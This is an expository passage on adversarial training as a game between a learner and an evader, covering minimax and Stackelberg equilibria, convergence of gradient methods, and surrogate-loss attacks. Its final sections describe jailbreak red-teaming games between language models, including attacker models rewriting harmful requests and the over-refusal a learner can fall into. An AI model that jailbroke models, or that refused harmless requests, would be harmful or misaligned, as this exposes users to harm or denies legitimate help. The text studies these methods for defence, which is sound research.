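Jin and colleagues point out that a global minimax point, where the learner minimizes the robust loss $\rho$, exists whenever the payoff is continuous and both strategy sets are compact. On compact sets, a small change in $\theta$ changes $f(\theta,\delta)$ only slightly for all $\delta$ at once, so the maximum over $\delta$ also changes only slightly. The robust loss is therefore continuous, and a continuous function on a compact set has a minimum. The argument doesn't need convexity because there is only one function to minimize, whereas a Nash equilibrium requires each player's strategy to be a best response to the other's.

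Finding a global minimax point is NP-hard in general, because it includes minimizing an arbitrary non-convex function as the special case where the evader's choice has no effect on the payoff. Otherwise, the learner must solve the inner maximization to compute $\rho$ for even one setting of the weights, and for a network this maximization is usually non-concave.

The order of moves stops mattering if both players may randomize, but global minimax points are still useful. Jin and colleagues use a sampling argument, like the earlier one for finite mixtures, to show that a learner can find a nearly optimal mixture by choosing a large enough number $N$ of networks at once, against an evader who attacks their average loss. This replaces an infinite-dimensional problem with a finite one, but one with $N$ times as many weights as a single network has.

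### Networks of a fixed size

Gao, Liu and Yu (2022), in *Achieve Optimal Adversarial Accuracy for Adversarial Deep Learning using Stackelberg Game*, apply this idea to a single network of given depth and width, which is what a learner trains in practice. They object that earlier existence results instead let the players choose from convex sets of distributions or functions. In their game, the learner picks the network's weights, each between $-E$ and $E$, and the evader picks a function that assigns an alteration of size at most $\varepsilon$ to every possible input.

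The set of all such functions is not compact, so the simple existence proof does not apply directly. Gao and colleagues solve this by letting the evader choose the worst alteration of each input separately. A worst alteration always exists because the loss is continuous and the permitted alterations form a compact set. Bounding the weights is then enough to guarantee a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which the learner chooses the network that minimizes the robust loss. Adversarial training tries to find this same network.

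On a finite sample, the learner's loss is highest when it moves first, lower in a mixed equilibrium, and lowest when the evader moves first, though some of these losses may be equal. In the two-feature game, the three losses are 1, 1/2 and 0. The game in which the evader moves first also has an equilibrium, in which the evader picks the altered sample that maximizes the loss of a learner who then trains on it.

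Gao and colleagues make a stronger claim about the margin loss, which is the highest score of any wrong class minus the score of the correct one. They state that the network that minimizes the average worst-case margin loss has the highest robust accuracy of any network with the same structure. They prove that an attack that maximizes the margin loss causes an error whenever an error is possible. They then assume that the weights with the lowest average margin loss also give the fewest errors, which does not follow.

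Minimizing the average margin loss can lead to a less accurate classifier under attack. For example, let the score be $wx$ with $w$ between −1 and 1, and take three positive examples at 1, 1 and −3, each of which the evader can move by 0.1. With $w=1$, the classifier gets two of the three right under attack, but its average margin loss is 0.43 because it is badly wrong on the third. With $w=-1$, it gets only one right, but its average margin loss is −0.23, the lowest possible. The existence theorem still holds, but the claim about accuracy needs a further assumption.

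With this loss, the game would have no equilibrium without the bound on the weights. Doubling the weights and biases of the last layer doubles every score, so a network with a negative robust margin loss can always lower it further by scaling them up. The equilibrium therefore depends on where the learner sets the bound.

If the payoff is accuracy itself, the game usually has a large family of equilibria. If no worst-case margin on a finite sample is exactly zero, a small enough change to the weights alters no classification under attack, so all nearby networks have the same robust accuracy. Gao and colleagues used this fact to retrain two small networks for clean accuracy while changing their parameters by at most 3%. On 50,000 CIFAR10 images, one network's clean accuracy rose from 72.2% to 75.4%, while its robust accuracy stayed at about 40.1%.

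### Local minimax points

Since global minimax points are hard to find, Jin and colleagues define a local version. The pair $(\theta^*,\delta^*)$ is a local minimax point if there are a radius $r_0>0$ and a function $h$, with $h(r)\to0$ as $r\to0$, such that for every $r\le r_0$

$$f(\theta^*,\delta)\le f(\theta^*,\delta^*)\le\max_{\|\delta'-\delta^*\|\le h(r)}f(\theta,\delta')$$

for all $\theta$ within $r$ of $\theta^*$ and all $\delta$ within $r$ of $\delta^*$. The left inequality is the same as in a local Nash equilibrium. On the right, the learner's alternative $\theta$ now faces the evader's best nearby response instead of the old attack. If $h(r)=0$, the evader cannot respond and the definition becomes that of a local Nash equilibrium, so every local Nash equilibrium is also a local minimax point.

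The definition includes the function $h$ because the evader may need to move farther than the learner did. Suppose the payoff is $-x^2+xy-\frac15y^2$, where the learner picks $x$ to minimize it and the evader picks $y$ to maximize it. If the learner moves from 0 to $r$ and the evader can move only as far as $r$, the payoff is at most $-\frac15r^2$, so the learner gains by leaving the origin. If the evader can move twice as far, it can raise the payoff to $\frac15r^2$, and the learner does better by staying at 0. The origin is therefore a local minimax point with $h(r)=2r$.

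Requiring $h(r)$ to shrink to zero keeps the definition local. In 1974 Evtushenko proposed a simpler definition, requiring only that the point be a global minimax point within some neighbourhood. Jin and colleagues show that whether a point meets this simpler definition can depend on the payoff far from it, because the neighbourhood may be large enough to contain a distant attack.

Local minimax points exist in some games that have no local Nash equilibrium. One such game has the payoff $\sin(x+y)$, where every pair with $x+y=\pi/2$ is a local minimax point. The evader can cancel any move the learner makes by moving equally far in the opposite direction, so the learner gains nothing by moving. The same is true of the ReLU detector when the input is harmless, because the evader follows the peak wherever the learner puts it.

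### The Schur-complement test

Suppose the payoff is smooth and neither player is at the edge of its strategy set. At a local minimax point both gradients must then vanish, as they do at a local Nash equilibrium. The second-order test is different, because it uses the mixed derivatives that the Nash test ignores. With the matrices of the previous section,

$$P=\nabla^2_{\theta\theta}f,\qquad Q=-\nabla^2_{\delta\delta}f,\qquad B=\nabla^2_{\theta\delta}f,$$

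a small move $a$ by the learner and $b$ by the evader changes the payoff by approximately

$$\tfrac12a^\top Pa+a^\top Bb-\tfrac12b^\top Qb.$$

If $Q$ is positive definite, the evader's best response to $a$ is $b=Q^{-1}B^\top a$. Substituting this leaves

$$\tfrac12a^\top\left(P+BQ^{-1}B^\top\right)a.$$

The matrix in brackets, $S=P+BQ^{-1}B^\top$, is a Schur complement and gives the curvature of the robust loss when the evader responds locally. A stationary point is a local minimax point if $Q\succ0$ and $S\succ0$, and Jin and colleagues call such points strict. Conversely, every local minimax point has $Q\succeq0$, and if $Q\succ0$ it also has $S\succeq0$. When $Q\succ0$, the term $BQ^{-1}B^\top$ is positive semidefinite, so the evader's response can only make moving less attractive to the learner.

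Jin and colleagues illustrate the difference with

$$f(x,y)=-x^2+5xy-y^2.$$

At the origin the second derivative in $x$ is −2, so the learner would gain by moving if the evader stayed at 0, and the origin is not a local Nash equilibrium. But it is a strict local minimax point, because $P=-2$, $Q=2$ and $B=5$ give $S=-2+25/2=10.5$. The evader's best response to $x$ is $y=2.5x$, which makes the payoff $5.25x^2$, so the learner loses by moving in either direction.

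### When the worst attack can jump

Local minimax points need not exist, even on a compact set. Jin and colleagues give the example $y^2-2xy$, with $x$ and $y$ both between −1 and 1. The payoff is convex in $y$, so the evader's local maxima lie at the two ends. If the attack stays near $y=1$, the payoff is about $1-2x$ and the learner gains by raising $x$; if it stays near $y=-1$, the learner gains by lowering $x$. The learner can therefore always gain by moving away from such a pair, so no pair satisfies the definition.

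The game has global minimax points at $x=0$ and $y=\pm1$, because $\max_yf(x,y)=1+2|x|$. If the learner raises $x$ slightly from 0, an evader who sees the whole interval switches from $y=1$ to $y=-1$, but a local evader cannot. The ReLU detector with a malicious input has no local minimax point for the same reason.

In ordinary minimization every global minimum is also a local one. Here a global minimax point can fail even to be stationary. Jin and colleagues demonstrate this with

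$$f(x,y)=0.2xy-\cos y,\qquad |x|\le1,\ |y|\le2\pi.$$

For each $x$ the evader has two interior local maxima, near $\pi$ and $-\pi$. At $x=0$ both give a payoff of 1. As $x$ rises, the attack near $\pi$ becomes more damaging and the one near $-\pi$ less so, and the opposite happens as $x$ falls. For small $x$ the robust loss is therefore about $1+0.2\pi|x|$, and the global minimax points are $(0,\pi)$ and $(0,-\pi)$. But the slope in $x$ at these points is $\pm0.2\pi$, or about $\pm0.63$. A learner who trains only against the attack at $\pi$ lowers $x$, which makes $-\pi$ the better attack.

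Jin and colleagues also give conditions that rule this out. Suppose the payoff is twice differentiable and, for every $\theta$, is strongly concave in the evader's choice near each local maximum, and every local maximum is global. Then every global minimax point is also a local minimax point. When the learner moves slightly, the maximum at $\delta^*$ also moves slightly and is still a local maximum, so by assumption it is still global. An evader who searches only nearby therefore does as much damage as one who searches everywhere.

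#### Do attacks on networks meet the conditions?

An evader meets these conditions if its penalty on squared distance is large enough, because its objective is then strongly concave and has a single maximum. Under the hard distance limits of adversarial training, whether the evader meets them depends on the network.

The best evidence for equal maxima is that the PGD restarts of Mądry and colleagues reached very similar losses. However, the theorem requires the maxima to be exactly equal. In the cosine example, the two maxima differ by only 0.013 when $x=0.01$, yet the slope at the global minimax point is far from zero. The restarts did not measure what matters, which is how the losses of the rival attacks change with the weights.

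Strong concavity is harder to satisfy because the cross-entropy loss of a ReLU network is convex in the input between kinks. The margin loss is piecewise linear in the input, and Gao and colleagues expect a worst alteration at a corner where several linear pieces meet, or where an edge between pieces reaches the boundary of the perturbation set. They argue that the worst alteration is unique for typical weights.

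Uniqueness of the worst alteration can replace the theorem's conditions. If the worst alteration at $\theta^*$ is unique, the payoff is continuous and the perturbation set is compact, then the worst alterations at nearby weights must lie close to it. A local evader can find them, so a global minimax point with a unique worst alteration is also a local minimax point, even if the loss has kinks.

But Gao and colleagues assume that there is a unique best alteration for every setting of the weights, which is impossible for an ordinary network because the loss is the same for every alteration when all the weights are zero. The optimum may also be atypical, since minimizing a maximum often pushes the learner to weights where two attacks tie, as in the cosine example and the ReLU detector. So uniqueness at randomly chosen weights does not imply uniqueness at the optimum.

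### Constraints and kinks

The Schur-complement test requires a smooth payoff and an interior point, but attacks on networks often end at a kink in the payoff or on the boundary of the perturbation set. If some coordinates of an attack are at their limits and the payoff has a non-zero slope in those coordinates, they stay at their limits when the learner makes a small move, so one can apply the test to the remaining coordinates. Other cases need a more general theory.

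In *Calm local optimality for nonconvex-nonconcave minimax problems*, Ma, Yao and colleagues (2023) call a local minimax point calm if the function $h$ satisfies $h(r)\le\kappa r$ for some constant $\kappa$ and all small $r$. The evader then needs to move at most $\kappa$ times as far as the learner. This makes second-order tests possible, because the terms in the expansion of the payoff are comparable only if the players' moves are of similar size.

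Their example comes from fair classification, where a learner wants a low loss on the worst of several categories. The second player puts a weight $y$ between 0 and 1 on one category and $1-y$ on the other, giving the payoff

$$y(-x^3+x)+(1-y)(-x^3)=-x^3+xy.$$

The origin is not a local Nash equilibrium, because the learner gains by raising $x$ when $y=0$. But if the second player can raise $y$ to $r$, the payoff at a small positive $x$ is $-x^3+rx$, which is positive whenever $x<\sqrt r$. The origin is therefore a calm local minimax point with $h(r)=r$, even though it lies on the boundary of the second player's strategy set.

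Some local minimax points are not calm. With the payoff $-x^3+x^2y^2-y^8$, an evader at the origin must respond to a small positive $x$ by moving at least about $\sqrt x$. The ratio of this move to the learner's grows without bound as $x$ shrinks to zero. The origin is a local minimax point with $h(r)=\sqrt{2r}$, but no constant $\kappa$ works. This happens only when the evader's payoff is very flat at its maximum. Ma and colleagues prove that the two definitions coincide if the evader's maximum satisfies a weak second-order condition, and all strict local minimax points are calm.

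Several other groups have extended the tests, with different restrictions. Ma and colleagues compare their work with three of these:

| Work | Payoff | Strategy sets |
|---|---|---|
| Jiang and Chen | May have kinks | Convex |
| Dai and Zhang | Smooth | Described by equations and inequalities |
| Zhang, Poupart and Yu | Smooth | Constrained, in some results convex |
| Ma and colleagues | May have kinks | Closed, possibly non-convex |

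The tests of Zhang, Poupart and Yu use the maximum payoff within a small neighbourhood, so applying them requires the evader's local solutions as well as the point itself. The tests of Ma and colleagues use only information at the point. Ma and colleagues also give a smooth, unconstrained example in which their test rejects a point that passes the test of Jiang and Chen but is not a local minimax point. Of the four frameworks, only theirs allows both kinks and non-convex sets, which can occur together when the game has a ReLU network and a restricted list of permitted edits.

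### An evader who moves faster

GDA is attracted to local minimax points if the evader moves fast enough compared with the learner. Let the evader be $\gamma$ times as fast. With very small steps, GDA then follows

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt}=-\frac1\gamma\nabla_\theta f,\qquad \frac{d\delta}{dt}=\nabla_\delta f.$$

*On Solving Minimax Optimization Locally* (Wang, Zhang and Ba, 2019) gives two payoffs for which GDA leads to the wrong result when both players move at equal speeds. For $-3x^2+4xy-y^2$, the origin is a strict local minimax point with $S=2$, but GDA moves away from it. For $3x^2+4xy+y^2$, GDA converges to the origin, although the evader would gain by moving from there in either direction.

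A faster evader corrects both errors. For two numbers $x$ and $y$, the origin attracts GDA if

$$\frac P\gamma+Q>0\qquad\text{and}\qquad PQ+B^2>0.$$

Both payoffs satisfy the second condition. In the first, $P=-6$ and $Q=2$, so GDA converges to the origin only if $\gamma>3$. In the second, $P=6$ and $Q=-2$, so GDA converges to the origin only if $\gamma<3$. Therefore, when the evader is more than three times as fast as the learner, GDA converges to the good point (the origin in the first payoff) and moves away from the bad one (the origin in the second).

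No fixed speed ratio works for every game. For any $\gamma$, Jin and colleagues construct a payoff with a strict local minimax point that GDA does not converge to, and another for which GDA converges to a point that is not locally optimal under either order of moves. The relation becomes exact only in the limit:

- Every strict local minimax point attracts GDA once $\gamma$ is large enough.
- Every point that attracts GDA for arbitrarily large $\gamma$ is either a strict local minimax point or a degenerate stationary point, meaning that $Q$ is singular there.

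The proof uses the rates at which the two players approach the point. When $\gamma$ is large and $Q$ is invertible, the evader adjusts quickly, at rates close to the eigenvalues of $Q$, while the learner moves slowly, at rates close to the eigenvalues of $S$ divided by $\gamma$. The point attracts both players only if all these rates are positive, which is the Schur-complement test.

This supports taking several attack steps for each update of the weights. Jin and colleagues note that when steps are small, a ratio of $\gamma$ has essentially the same effect as $\gamma$ attack steps per training step. But the theorem does not give a number of attack steps that is always enough. In the examples above, the threshold is $-P/Q$, so the evader needs more steps where its payoff is flatter. The ratio also depends on the players' step sizes, so the 40 attack steps that Mądry and colleagues used on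 MNIST correspond to $\gamma=40$ only if both players take steps of the same size.

Adversarial training also differs from the GDA in the theorem because PGD starts each attack afresh, whereas the theorem's evader continues smoothly from its last attack. This makes PGD closer to an approximate maximizer, for which Jin and colleagues have a separate convergence result.

In a ReLU network with cross-entropy, $Q$ is never positive definite at an interior point between kinks. Any such point that attracts GDA for arbitrarily large $\gamma$ must therefore be degenerate, and the theorem, which makes an exception for degenerate points, does not show that it is locally optimal. The theorem also applies only near stationary points, so GDA may still cycle without reaching one.

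### Correcting the gradient steps

A very fast evader means a very slow learner. Wang and colleagues avoid this by changing the evader's step. They call the curve of the evader's local best responses the ridge. If the players are on the ridge and only the learner moves, they fall off it. Their method, follow-the-ridge, adds the shift in the best response that the learner's step causes:

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\alpha\nabla_\theta f,\qquad \delta_{t+1}=\delta_t+\beta\nabla_\delta f-\alpha\,Q^{-1}B^\top\nabla_\theta f,$$

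where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the two players' step sizes. In the payoff $-3x^2+4xy-y^2$ the ridge is the line $y=2x$. On this line the slope in $x$ is $2x$, so the learner moves towards 0. The correction moves $y$ by twice as much as $x$, which keeps both players on the line until they reach the origin.

Wang and colleagues assume that $Q$ is invertible and prove that, with suitable step sizes, strict local minimax points are the only points that strictly attract their method. Near such a point, the rates of convergence are the eigenvalues of $Q$ and $S$, scaled by the step sizes. These eigenvalues are real, so the players do not spiral around the solution as they can under GDA. Real eigenvalues also make ordinary momentum effective, which speeds up convergence when the curvature differs widely between directions.

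Each step requires solving a linear system in the evader's Hessian. In adversarial training this Hessian splits into one block per image, but for CIFAR10 each block has 3,072 rows and columns. The assumption that $Q$ is invertible can also fail for a ReLU network, for example when the scores, and so the loss, do not change in some direction of the input.

Fiez, Chasnov and Ratliff (2019), in *Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Stackelberg Games*, correct the learner's step instead. Their learner takes into account that the evader's best response will shift, so in a zero-sum game it follows the total derivative

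$$\nabla_\theta f+BQ^{-1}\nabla_\delta f.$$

Fiez and colleagues call the solutions differential Stackelberg equilibria. At these points, the evader is at a local best response, the total derivative of the learner's loss is zero, and the second total derivative of that loss is positive definite. Jin and colleagues point out that this definition implicitly requires $Q$ to be invertible, in which case the equilibria are exactly the strict local minimax points. Fiez and colleagues prove that, in zero-sum games, the only stable points of their corrected dynamics are differential Stackelberg equilibria. In their method, the evader still learns faster than the learner, because the learner's correction assumes that the evader is close to its best response.

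They also trained GANs with ordinary simultaneous gradient steps and found that training could settle at points that were Stackelberg but not Nash equilibria, and that the networks performed well there. Berard and colleagues had also found good generators at points that were not Nash equilibria. The order of moves may explain why such points can be stable and useful.

In a zero-sum game, the correction to the learner's gradient vanishes once the evader has reached an interior local best response, because $\nabla_\delta f$ is then zero. This leaves only the gradient on the attacked inputs, which adversarial training uses. If the evader maximizes a payoff other than the learner's loss, the gradient of that loss in $\delta$ can be nonzero at the evader's best response, so the correction need not vanish. A learner who ignores it can then miss the Stackelberg equilibrium, even if the evader always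 responds perfectly.

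## Games in which learner and evader have different payoffs

An email fraudster wants money from the people who read the message. The mail provider loses users when fraud gets through and when its filter blocks honest mail. The fraudster earns nothing when the filter blocks an invoice between two strangers, or when a message passes the filter but is too heavily disguised to persuade anyone. A zero-sum model would count both outcomes as gains for the evader. Brückner and colleagues avoid this by giving each player its own objective to minimize, but their game is guaranteed to have an equilibrium only when those objectives are convex.

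There is also a technical reason for separate payoffs, even if the evader only wants the classifier to err. Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, argue that a surrogate loss is a suitable objective for the learner but a misleading one for the evader.

### Why maximizing the surrogate loss can fail

Suppose the classifier gives the correct class a probability $p$, so that the cross-entropy is $-\log p$. If the classifier errs, some other class is at least as probable, so $p\le1/2$ and the cross-entropy is at least $\log 2$. The cross-entropy divided by $\log 2$ is therefore an upper bound on the classification error. A learner who lowers this bound limits how often the classifier can err, but an evader who raises it may leave the error at zero.

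Robey and colleagues illustrate this with two possible outputs of a classifier. With ten classes, their example can take these values:

| | Probability of correct class | Highest probability of a wrong class | Cross-entropy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Attack A** | 0.11 | 0.10 | 2.21 | Correct |
| **Attack B** | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.71 | Error |

An evader who maximizes cross-entropy picks attack A and fails to cause an error. With $K$ classes, a correct classification requires $p\ge1/K$, so its cross-entropy is at most $\log K$. For ten classes, a loss between 0.69 and 2.30 can occur with either a correct classification or an error. With two classes this range disappears, and an attack that maximizes cross-entropy causes an error whenever one is possible, so the objection applies only to problems with three or more classes.

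Robey and colleagues also give an example with an explicit classifier and perturbation set. The input has two coordinates, and the scores of the three classes are

$$(-x_2,\,-x_1,\,x_1).$$

The input $(0,-1)$ belongs to the first class, and the evader may move it a distance of at most 0.8. The evader maximizes the cross-entropy by moving it by $(0,0.8)$. The scores become $(0.2,0,0)$ and the loss is 0.97, but the classifier is still right. If the evader instead moves the input by about $(0.57,0.57)$, the scores become $(0.43,-0.57,0.57)$ and the classifier picks the third class, although the loss is only 0.92. The first attack raises the probability of both wrong classes, but an error requires only one of them to overtake the correct class.

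### The bilevel formulation

Let $s_j(\theta,x)$ be the score that the classifier gives to class $j$. The margin of a wrong class is

$$M_j(\theta,x,y)=s_j(\theta,x)-s_y(\theta,x),$$

which is positive when that class beats the correct one. Robey and colleagues let the evader maximize the largest margin while the learner minimizes the surrogate loss $L$:

$$\min_\theta\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n L(\theta,x_i+\delta_i^*,y_i)$$

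$$\text{subject to}\quad \delta_i^*\in\arg\max_{\delta\in S}\ \max_{j\ne y_i}M_j(\theta,x_i+\delta,y_i).$$

This is a bilevel problem, because the solution of one optimization problem appears as a constraint in another. As in the game of Gao and colleagues, if any permitted alteration causes an error, an exact solution of the evader's problem does too. The learner here keeps the cross-entropy, whereas in their game the learner uses the margin loss, as the evader does.

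Robey and colleagues start from a zero-sum game over the classification error and give each player a different substitute for that error. The evader still aims only to increase the learner's error, so their argument doesn't depend on whether real fraudsters want the opposite of what mail providers want.

The usual surrogate-based training keeps a guarantee of robustness if the evader solves the inner maximization exactly, although Robey and colleagues also claim that it loses all such guarantees. The scaled cross-entropy is an upper bound on the error for every alteration, so its maximum over the perturbation set is an upper bound on the worst-case error. A learner who lowers the robust loss $\rho$ therefore lowers this bound. The bilevel formulation gives a tighter bound because it evaluates the loss at the attack with the largest margin, where the loss may be below its maximum. In the three-class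 example, the surrogate bound is 1.40 and the bilevel bound is 1.33, while the worst-case error is 1. The objection to the surrogate is thus stronger for testing a classifier than for training one.

### The BETA algorithm and its results

Robey and colleagues call their attack BETA, for "best targeted attack". For an input with $K$ possible classes it works as follows:

1. Choose a starting alteration $\delta_j$ for each of the $K-1$ wrong classes.
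2. For a fixed number of steps, move each $\delta_j$ in a direction that raises $M_j$, using a standard optimizer such as RMSprop, and then return it to the perturbation set.
3. Use the $\delta_j$ with the largest margin.

In BETA adversarial training, the learner then takes a gradient step on the cross-entropy at the altered input. The guarantee assumes that step 2 finds the true maximum for each class. For a neural network, these maximization problems are usually non-concave, so BETA can miss an error for the same reason PGD can.

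Robey and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR10, with changes to each pixel limited to 8/255, and tested each network against five attacks. The table gives each network's lowest accuracy across the five. "Best" is the network that did best on held-out data during training, and "last" is the network at the end of training.

| Training method | Clean accuracy, last | Under attack, best | Under attack, last |
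|---|---|---|---|
| **PGD, 10 steps** | 83.2% | 43.6% | 39.5% |
| **BETA, 10 steps** | 85.3% | 44.3% | 44.1% |
| **BETA, 20 steps** | 81.7% | 45.3% | 45.3% |

With early stopping, the advantage over PGD training is small, and MART, a refinement of PGD training, reached 44.8%. At the end of training the advantage is at least 4.7 points because of robust overfitting, in which the PGD-trained network's accuracy under attack on test data falls as training continues. Robey and colleagues attribute this overfitting to the surrogate and say that their formulation eliminates it. In their experiments the drop nearly disappears for this network and data set, but the experiments do not establish the cause. A two-class problem would test their explanation, because the margin and the cross-entropy have the same worst attacks when there are only two classes. If PGD training still overfitted, the mismatch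 between surrogate and error could not be the explanation.

BETA also requires more computation. With ten classes, a 20-step BETA attack needs 180 gradient steps per input, compared with 10 for the PGD training in the table.

BETA tests existing classifiers faster than the standard alternative, AutoAttack, which combines four attacks and uses 100 iterations with five restarts. Robey and colleagues compared AutoAttack with 30 steps of BETA on nine robust CIFAR10 networks from other groups. BETA ran about five times as fast on average, but AutoAttack found slightly more errors on every network, so BETA's accuracy estimates were 0.03 to 0.17 percentage points higher. APGD-T, one of AutoAttack's component attacks, also found slightly more errors than BETA on eight of the networks with the same 30 steps, and tied on the ninth. The comparison supports attacks that target one wrong class at a time,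 but it doesn't show that BETA is the best of them. It also doesn't measure how well BETA-trained networks resist AutoAttack.

### Ties and missing equilibria

Once payoffs differ, the order of moves can matter even when both players randomize. In the version of the two-feature game where removing feature a reduces the evader's payoff by 0.2, the learner lowers the escape rate from 50% to 41% by committing to check a with probability 0.59.

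The learner would like to lower the escape rate to exactly 40%. If it checks a with probability $p$, the evader's expected payoff is $p-0.2$ from removing a and $1-p$ from removing b. For $p<0.6$ the evader removes b, and the escape rate is $1-p$. For $p>0.6$ the evader removes a, and the escape rate is $p$. At $p=0.6$ both moves give the evader an expected payoff of 0.4, but the escape rate is 40% if it removes b and 60% if it removes a.

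To define the learner's loss at a tie, let $B(\theta)$ be the set of the evader's best responses and $C_L$ the learner's cost. There are two standard conventions:

$$C_{\text{opt}}(\theta)=\min_{\delta\in B(\theta)}C_L(\theta,\delta),\qquad C_{\text{pess}}(\theta)=\max_{\delta\in B(\theta)}C_L(\theta,\delta).$$

An optimistic Stackelberg equilibrium minimizes the learner's loss when the evader breaks ties in the learner's favor, and a pessimistic one minimizes it when the evader breaks ties against the learner. In the two-feature game, the optimistic learner picks $p=0.6$ and expects a rate of 40%. The pessimistic learner can get as close to 40% as it likes by approaching 0.6 from below, but at 0.6 the rate jumps to 60%. It therefore has no best choice, and no pessimistic equilibrium exists, even though the strategy sets are compact and the payoffs are continuous.

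An optimistic equilibrium always exists under the same two assumptions. To prove this, we can take a sequence of commitments whose optimistic costs approach the lowest possible value, and pair each with the best response that the learner prefers. Some subsequence of these pairs converges by compactness. By continuity, the limiting response is still a best response to the limiting commitment, and the limiting pair gives the learner that lowest value.

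In a zero-sum game the two conventions agree, because all best responses give the learner the same loss, $\rho(\theta)$. In the two-feature game they disagree, but this makes little difference because the learner can break the tie by choosing 0.59. The learner can't always break ties this way. If two frauds earn the same profit against every filter but one does more harm to the provider's users, no change of filter will make the fraudster prefer the less harmful one.

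Ties also affect the bilevel formulation. Suppose one attack produces the scores $(0,0.1,0)$ and another $(0,-3,0.1)$, where the first class is correct. Both have a largest margin of 0.1, but their cross-entropies are 1.13 and 0.77, so the learner's loss depends on which attack the evader uses. Robey and colleagues also propose a smoothed version that trains on the attacks for all wrong classes, with weights proportional to $e^{\mu M_j}$ for a constant $\mu>0$, so attacks for different classes get equal weight when their margins are equal.

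### The case for a zero-sum model

A zero-sum model has a large advantage when the learner knows little about the evader, because the robust loss's guarantee holds whatever the evader wants. The learner needs the right perturbation set but does not have to estimate the evader's profits.

In the two-feature game, relying on such an estimate can increase escapes. Checking each feature half the time limits escapes to 50% against any evader. Checking a with probability 0.59 lowers this to 41%, but only if removing a costs the evader more than 0.18. If the true cost is 0.17, the evader removes a and escapes 59% of the time. A learner who believes the cost is 0.2 but isn't sure could check a with probability 0.55 instead. It would then expect an escape rate of 45%, which would hold as long as the true cost exceeded 0.1.

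The evader may also fail to choose its best response. *Beyond Best Response* (2026) studies attackers who choose better options more often, with a parameter for how reliably they do so. In a security game with eight nodes, the defender's utility was −47.34 against a nearly random attacker, fell to −51.19 against a somewhat more reliable one, and then approached the standard Stackelberg value of −48.94 as reliability increased further. A less rational evader can therefore be harder to defend against than a fully rational one.

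This defence of the zero-sum model works better against the fraudster argument than against the argument of Robey and colleagues, whose evader already aims for the worst case. It also assumes that the learner's loss includes everything the learner cares about. That assumption can fail when language models are trained to refuse harmful requests.

### Equilibria between language models

In this setting, the evader is a language model that rewrites a request, and the learner is a second language model that answers it. A separate model judges the answer. The learner can err by helping with a harmful request or by refusing a harmless one.

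Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) analyse a zero-sum version in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*. The learner's reward is −1 for an unsafe answer and at least 0 for a safe one, including a refusal. They prove that in a Nash equilibrium the learner answers every prompt safely. If some prompt led to an unsafe answer, the evader could always send it, and the learner would get −1. The learner could then do better by refusing everything, so their strategies would not be an equilibrium.

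The proof treats the answer to each prompt as fixed, but language models usually draw their answers at random. Suppose the learner answers one prompt unsafely 10% of the time, and its reward is 1 for a safe answer and -1 for an unsafe one. Its expected reward is then 0.8. If the evader can reduce the learner's expected reward to 0 with another prompt, it never sends the first prompt, and the learner has no reason to correct the unsafe answers.

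Wen, He and colleagues (2026), in *MAGIC*, close this gap by requiring a subgame perfect equilibrium, in which the learner gives a best response to every possible prompt, including prompts the evader never sends. The learner never gives an unsafe answer, because a refusal always earns more. They assume that the equilibrium is unique or that an arbitrary rule breaks ties. The safety result doesn't depend on the rule, because all the learner's best responses are safe.

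A learner can be safe at equilibrium without being useful. *Reflections and Fragments* (2026) proves that in a game with only malicious requests, a learner that refuses everything forms a Nash equilibrium with any best response by the evader. Liu et al. and Wen et al. therefore include harmless requests in training and penalize the learner for refusing them.

In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) abandon the zero-sum payoff. They argue that an evader rewarded for every bad answer can succeed too easily, by making the learner produce gibberish. In their method, AdvGame, the evader earns a reward when the learner complies with a harmful request or deflects a harmless one. This leads the evader to look for prompts that make the learner mistake one kind of request for the other.

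Paulus and colleagues also claim a unique Nash equilibrium. Each player has a penalty, of strength $\beta$, for moving away from a reference model. If the learner can choose the probability of every answer freely, its best strategy is

$$\pi^*(y\mid c,s,x)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{R(c,s,x,y)/\beta},$$

where $s$ is the original request, $c$ says whether it was harmful, $x$ is the rewritten prompt, $y$ is the answer and $R$ is the learner's reward. The penalty makes this best response unique, so it also removes ties. The evader's best response is unique for the same reason.

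However, the trained learner sees only $x$, as Paulus and colleagues acknowledge. If the same prompt can come from a harmful or a harmless request, the best answer depends on how often the evader produces it from each kind of request. The learner's problem then depends on the evader's strategy, so the proof of uniqueness no longer applies. The result also assumes that the learner can choose its probabilities freely, whereas a network sets them through shared weights.

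### What training achieves

Paulus and colleagues compared AdvGame with the self-play method of Liu and colleagues, in which one model plays both roles. The table shows their results for Qwen2.5-7B, a language model with about seven billion parameters. The first four rows give the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded.

| Test | Original model | Zero-sum self-play | AdvGame |
|---|---|---|---|
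| **HarmBench, fixed attacks** | 31.6 | 16.8 | 4.7 |
| **WildJailbreak, fixed attacks** | 69.6 | 41.1 | 8.5 |
| **PAIR, adaptive readable prompts** | 45.0 | 37.2 | 7.2 |
| **GCG, adaptive unreadable text** | 61.6 | 23.4 | 25.3 |
| **Harmless WildJailbreak requests answered** | 100.0 | 98.4 | 94.4 |

AdvGame did much better than self-play against readable attacks, which it was designed for, but slightly worse against GCG. On Llama3.1-8B it answered only 69.9% of the harmless WildJailbreak requests, down from 98.8% for the original model, so some of its safety there came with many more refusals.

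The different payoffs explain only part of the gain. AdvGame also uses separate models for the two players, has the judge compare pairs of answers instead of scoring them singly, and generates training examples from a moving average of each model. In a version closer to self-play, which kept the separate models and payoffs but scored answers singly, 14.9% of HarmBench attacks and 22.3% of WildJailbreak attacks still succeeded. Most of the improvement on HarmBench therefore came with the other changes. When the evader was not trained to attack better, the attack success rate rose only from 4.7% to 5.1% on HarmBench, but from 8.5% to 16.6% on WildJailbreak.

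Researchers disagree about whether the players should share parameters. Paulus and colleagues argue that a model able to write harmful attacks will be unsafe as a learner. *Be Your Own Red Teamer* (2026) uses shared parameters with zero-sum rewards, on the grounds that opposite rewards stabilize training and prevent both objectives from improving at once.

None of these measurements shows that training reached an equilibrium. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the learner became almost perfectly safe against its own evader. But on Qwen2.5-14B, 37.2% of harmful WildJailbreak prompts still succeeded, down from 74.2% before training. At the equilibrium in their theorem, no harmful prompt would succeed. Liu and colleagues state that the theorem does not guarantee convergence.

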